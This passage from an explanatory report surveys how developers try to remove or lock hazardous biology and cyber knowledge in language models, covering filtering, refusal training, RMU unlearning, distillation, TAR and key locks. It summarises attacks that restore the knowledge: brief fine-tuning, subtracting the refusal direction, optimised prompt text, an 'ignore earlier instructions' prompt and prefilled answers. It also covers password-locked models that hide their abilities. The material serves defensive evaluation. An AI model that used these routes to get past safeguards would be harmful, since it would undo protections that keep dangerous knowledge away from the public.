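### Could a capable model work it out by itself?

A filter removes texts about a subject, but a model may still be able to reconstruct part of that subject from general knowledge. Someone who understands chemistry well can often work out a reaction that no textbook describes. Language models can also learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short phrases scattered through English web pages.

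As the unfiltered protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with experiments. The filtered models improved by 0.071, about a third as much, even though they had never been trained on a viral protein. Nearly all of the loss from filtering came from a few virus families, with hardly any from some others.

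Public safety depends on what a filtered model can do, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. Supporters of filtering can point out that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size in several of these studies, but that gap only measures how far a large filtered model lags behind a large unfiltered one.

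Almost all of the evidence also comes from models that answer immediately or only predict text. Current frontier models are much larger and can reason at length before they answer, and missing facts would be easiest to reconstruct during that reasoning. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data. Until someone compares large reasoning models trained with and without data filtering, a laboratory shouldn't treat a low WMDP score as proof that its model is safe.

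### Where useful and harmful knowledge overlap

Filters that remove a whole field seem to give more durable protection than filters for a niche topic, as Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies. But broad filters also remove more useful knowledge than narrow ones. A hospital is unlikely to buy a model that knows nothing about viruses, and the strict Wikipedia filter made the model worse at medicine and chemistry.

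In biology, a compromise looks possible. Using token filtering to remove medical knowledge only slightly reduced a model's ability in biology, and Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop in performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. A laboratory can also keep the dangerous capability in a separate module for customers who need it for a good reason. It must then vet those customers, because a dishonest researcher with access to the module has the whole capability.

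Computer security skills are harder to keep out of a model because attack and defence use the same skills, and much of that skill is reading code carefully. Roland and colleagues made their model worse at predicting cybersecurity texts but didn't test whether it could still find flaws in a program. Anthropic concedes that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

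If an insurer uses its model only to read claims letters, the model doesn't need most programming knowledge either, so the laboratory could remove far more than the security texts. If the insurer also wants the model to maintain its software, the laboratory has to leave in the skills that an attacker would need.

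## Can a capability be removed or locked after training?

Retraining a model on filtered data would cost a laboratory most of what it spent on the original, but it can still change the finished weights. Refusal training, the lightest change, alters how the model responds to a request but leaves the knowledge in place. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge. A lock keeps the knowledge in the weights but makes it unusable without a secret.

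### Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of refusal training, uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the preferred answer was one of 80 stock refusals, and the rejected answer was the correct one.

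The trained model's score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its knowledge of the subject seemed to be almost gone. The researchers then fine-tuned it on ten harmless examples, and its score rose to 57.0%. Ten harmless examples can't teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Refusal seems to depend on a small part of the model's internal calculations. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Earlier research traced refusals to a single direction among these numbers, roughly a fixed pattern that appears when a request looks harmful. If someone with access to the activations subtracts this pattern, the model tends to answer such requests.

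### How unlearning works

The best-known unlearning method for dangerous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP in 2024. It fine-tunes the model on harmful texts, such as papers close to the WMDP biology questions, and on harmless texts from Wikipedia. Training reduces the sum of two losses:

- Forget loss: the average of |a − c·u|² over the tokens of the harmful texts.
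- Retain loss: the average of |a − a₀|² over the tokens of the harmless texts, multiplied by a constant, α.

Here a stands for the activations at one chosen layer, and a₀ for those at the same layer in an unchanged copy of the model. The direction u is random and stays fixed throughout training. The constant c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets how much the harmless texts count.

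If the layer had only two numbers per token, u was (0.6, 0.8) and c was 10, the target for every harmful token would be (6, 8). A harmful token with activations (1, 2) adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss, so training pushes it strongly towards the target. A harmless token that has drifted from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9) adds only 0.02α, so training pulls it gently back. After training, harmful texts all produce similar, unusually large activations that the later layers can't process properly.

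RMU cut the WMDP biology score of Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, from 75.3% to 30.7%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The damage was concentrated in neighbouring subjects, and the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry, since they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

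Li and colleagues also looked for traces of the missing knowledge. A simple classifier using the model's activations did little better than chance at picking the right answers. An automated search found a jailbreak for the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the model treated with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. However, RMU changes the weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues conceded that it might be hiding the knowledge more than removing it.

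### Ten harmless examples bring most of it back

Łucki and colleagues tested this suspicion on Zephyr-7B by comparing RMU with refusal training and negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that trains the model away from unwanted answers. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | Refusal training | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
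| None | 27.9% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 57.0% | 61.6% | 52.7% |
| Cancelling a direction in the activations | 50.7% | 64.7% | 45.1% |
| Putting a specially optimised text before the question | 49.0% | 53.9% | 46.0% |

All three attacks restored the knowledge more completely after RMU than after refusal training, although RMU was meant to be the deeper change. NPO resisted the attacks somewhat better than RMU but damaged general knowledge more. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples fully restored the knowledge regardless of the method used.

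A low score just after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a capability is gone. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) makes the same point and notes that even harmless fine-tuning for another purpose can restore behaviour that seemed to have been removed. The insurer, for example, might fine-tune the model to interpret its claims letters better.

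Even if an unlearning method makes a model's outputs closely match those of a model that never had the knowledge, a little training can still bring the knowledge back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the ideal case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. The same happened with a model that had learned multiplication and division.

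### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues found a remedy in the same experiment. When they trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, it later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Its weights had never stored any Korean, and imitating the English-only model's outputs gave it little chance to learn any.

A laboratory has no ideal model to imitate, but it can make a rough substitute by applying an ordinary unlearning method to its own model, then distil that substitute into a fresh model. This worked with RMU and two other methods, and in some tests the new model resisted retraining almost as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depends on how well the unlearning method suppressed the capability. In the arithmetic test, RMU did this less cleanly than the best alternative, and the distilled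 model was correspondingly weaker.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, shrinks every weight and adds random noise:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

This α is unrelated to the one in RMU. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a small random amount. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one until it works properly again. A larger α erases more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to sort all of it.

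Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters, 700 times smaller than the laboratory's. On Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, UNDO made the WMDP knowledge harder to restore in every setup. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. This explanation is plausible, and a laboratory with enough computing power could test it.

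If the laboratory plans to distil the insurer's model into a cheaper version anyway, unlearning beforehand adds little to the bill.

### Training against the attacker

Tamper-resistant training leaves the model in one piece and tries to make later fine-tuning fail. The most prominent version is TAR, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It works as follows:

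1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
2. Make a copy and fine-tune it on harmful text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how confidently the attacked copy predicts harmful text.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would leave the copy less confident, while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text steady.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other simulated attacks, 750 times in total.

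Tamirisa and colleagues attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. With TAR, the model's average biology score after these attacks was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the unprotected model. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects the team removed. They designed TAR to resist only fine-tuning and left jailbreaks out of scope.

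Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found TAR's protection much weaker. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, each time with the training examples in a different random order. For each attack, at least one run brought the biology score above 60%. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Much of TAR's effect seemed to come from making the first steps of an attacker's training unstable, and slightly different training settings avoided this instability.

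The score of one version of the TAR model rose from about 25% to more than 45% without any fine-tuning when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the usual chat format and read the full answers. The developers then released a second version, which corrected a mistake in the training data and no longer had this weakness. But the second version often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on school-level maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful request, presumably because the new training had damaged its refusals.

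Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened. A claim about TAR would similarly have to state which attacks TAR withstands and for how long.

### Have the methods improved by 2026?

Some methods of making unlearning harder to reverse now need much less computing. Ordinary unlearning tends to leave the weights where a small change brings the knowledge back. Sharpness-aware training searches for the most damaging small change at each step and trains the model to withstand it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that this matches TAR's resistance with far less computing. It is a weaker defence against a persistent attacker, since it lost much of its effect in Lee and colleagues' comparison when relearning continued for 500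 steps.

A newer method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested SEAM and TAR and found that simple attacks can bypass them.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reported a similar result on three small models, including a version of Llama 3.2 with a self-destructive safeguard. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with a prewritten opening for the model's answer. Another removed refusals by editing the model's activations. Both substantially increased the number of harmful responses. Defences built to stop retraining evidently don't stop someone from getting harmful responses through prompting.

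Other researchers have had good results against hostile prompts. *DUET* (2026) starts with a model instructed to withhold a subject, in this case the Harry Potter books. On 500 questions, the instruction cut the model's score from 39.99 to 4.52, but a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions raised the score to 37.62. DUET then trains a model to imitate the instructed one without being given the instruction. That model's score stayed low with or without the hostile prompt, because it had no instruction to override. This is encouraging, but the Harry Potter books are a much narrower subject than virology.

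*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method in which the serving software steers the activations away from the unwanted subject while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. On an ordinary computer, the user could switch the steering off. On Zephyr-7B, the method reduced the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, and the MMLU score from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU had left the same model at 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions.

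### Models that need a key

A key-locked network is useless to anyone who copies it without permission. Researchers built and tested several in 2020 and 2021, using small networks that classify tiny images.

| Lock | What the key does | Effect without the right key | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled input | Sets the order in which to shuffle the pixels of each picture | Accuracy of 26% instead of 95% | Fine-tuning on 2% of the training data raised accuracy by 20 points |
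| Deep-Lock | Decrypts every weight | Random answers | The weights are readable in memory while the model runs |
| AdvParams | Identifies and restores 23 to 48 altered weights | Accuracy falls by more than 80% | Selective fine-tuning restored accuracy to 56–64% |
| Chip lock | Tells a special chip which signs to flip | Accuracy falls by 70–80% | Fine-tuning on a small part of the training data restored high accuracy |

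The chip lock gives each artificial neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs, a secret bit during training. If the bit is 1, the chip reverses the sign of the sum, so 3 becomes −3. The network learns to work with these reversals. On a chip without the key, the same weights give the wrong sums, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

These locks were easy to weaken when the attacker had some of the original training pictures. The results may not carry over to language models, which learn from far more data and whose training text is harder to collect. Deep-Lock has to decrypt the weights before using them, which creates the problem that enclaves were designed to solve. Its key also took time to apply, and predictions took more than twice as long.

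A key lock also doesn't limit what a licensed user can do. Anyone with the key can use the whole model and ask it anything, as the insurer can once the laboratory's key service has approved its enclave.

Credential locks are closer to what the laboratory wants, since they restrict only part of what a language model can do. SudoLM, a 2024 design, trains a model to use restricted knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret key, and to decline otherwise. In one of its tests, the restricted knowledge was medical. A hospital with the key could then use medical knowledge that an insurer running the same weights without the key could not.

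However, the model still contains the knowledge when a user lacks the key. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models that imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring out the full ability without the password, and could unlock other abilities behind different passwords. A credential can also leak without a technical attack if an authorised user tells it to a colleague.

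### What changes inside an enclave?

Fine-tuning attacks require permission to change the weights, and attacks that subtract a direction require access to the activations. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that users of a closed model can do neither. If the enclave is sound and P only runs the model, the company should likewise be limited to prompts, even though the machine is in its own building. This is an inference from what each attack requires, not the result of a test inside an enclave.

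Running the model in an enclave changes which methods are worth using. Li and colleagues designed RMU for a service whose users see only the outputs. An enclave restores that condition, while RMU looks poor when anyone can fine-tune the model. TAR becomes harder to justify because it reduces the model's general capabilities to protect against fine-tuning, which the enclave already blocks. Steering the activations becomes more attractive because, if the steering is part of the measured program, the company can't turn it off without failing attestation.

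Prompts can recover some knowledge after unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and another method by adding five worked examples or rewriting the question, for instance as a poem. Accuracy rose by up to 1,750%, but that figure overstates the recovery because such an increase is possible only from a starting score below about 5.4%. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so the model may not have been giving usable answers before the prompts were changed.

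*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) attributes many reported recoveries of unlearned knowledge to the format of the answers, but it also finds that specific prompts do extract knowledge after some unlearning methods. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model that does well on plain questions may still reveal the knowledge to someone trying to extract it.

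The optimised text in Łucki and colleagues' experiment is a particular worry because, although finding it required the weights, anyone can then paste it into a prompt. If one customer breaks its enclave and finds such a text, every other customer with the same weights could use it without breaking their own enclaves. The laboratory could respond with a filter in a new version of P, provided it hears about the text.

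P can narrow the options a little by refusing to let the company write the beginning of the model's answer, which rules out part of the attack in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*. It still has to allow system prompts, because the insurer needs them to explain its policies.

The laboratory also has to avoid restoring the knowledge by accident. According to *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025), storing the weights at lower precision can bring back unlearned material. Laboratories routinely compress models this way to fit them on fewer GPUs. The safety tests should therefore use the compressed weights that the insurer will receive.

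### If the enclave breaks or allows fine-tuning

An insurer that extracts the weights can undo RMU by fine-tuning on a handful of examples. The enclave and the unlearning are therefore not independent barriers, since an attacker who gets past the first needs little extra work to remove the second. A model trained on filtered data, or distilled after unlearning, would still lack most of the knowledge, which is the main reason to use these more expensive methods when theft would be dangerous. If the laboratory trusts its enclave and worries only about prompts, RMU may be enough.

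A fine-tuning option in P causes similar trouble without any theft. Checking the insurer's training examples for dangerous material would not have caught the problem in Łucki and colleagues' experiment, where the examples were harmless. P could instead test the model after each round of fine-tuning and refuse to run it if its score on hazardous questions had risen. This would still miss knowledge the test doesn't cover, so a laboratory that wants to offer fine-tuning should probably start from filtered or distilled weights.

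Combining data filtering with a change made after training may also be worthwhile. The combination kept O'Brien and colleagues' models from using biology texts in the prompt until fine-tuning undid the protection. If the enclave is sound and has no fine-tuning option, the company can't undo the protection this way.

Li and colleagues suggest keeping the original model and serving it only to approved users with a good reason to need the knowledge, such as virologists and security professionals. The key service could enforce this by releasing the original model's key only to their organisations. Staff would never receive the key, so they couldn't pass it on as they could a password in a prompt.

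| Method | What it changes | What defeats it | Does a sound enclave help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How the model responds to harmful requests | Jailbreaks, brief fine-tuning, edited activations | Yes, but not against jailbreaks |
| RMU | Activations on harmful text, through the weights of three layers | Brief fine-tuning, edited activations, some prompts | Yes, but some prompts still work |
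| Steering at run time | Activations while the model runs | Running the weights without the steering | Yes, if the measurement covers the steering |
| Unlearning, then distillation | The whole model, through fresh or damaged weights | Longer retraining on the missing subject | Yes, but the method also gives some protection after theft |
| TAR | The weights, so that simulated fine-tuning fails | Repeated or varied fine-tuning, some attacks without fine-tuning | Yes, and it makes much of TAR unnecessary |
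| Key-locked network | Inputs, weights or the signs of sums | Fine-tuning on some of the original data, or reading decrypted weights | Yes, but a user with the key has no limits |
| Credential-locked language model | Answers to prompts without the credential | Fine-tuning, or a leaked credential | Yes, but not against a leak |
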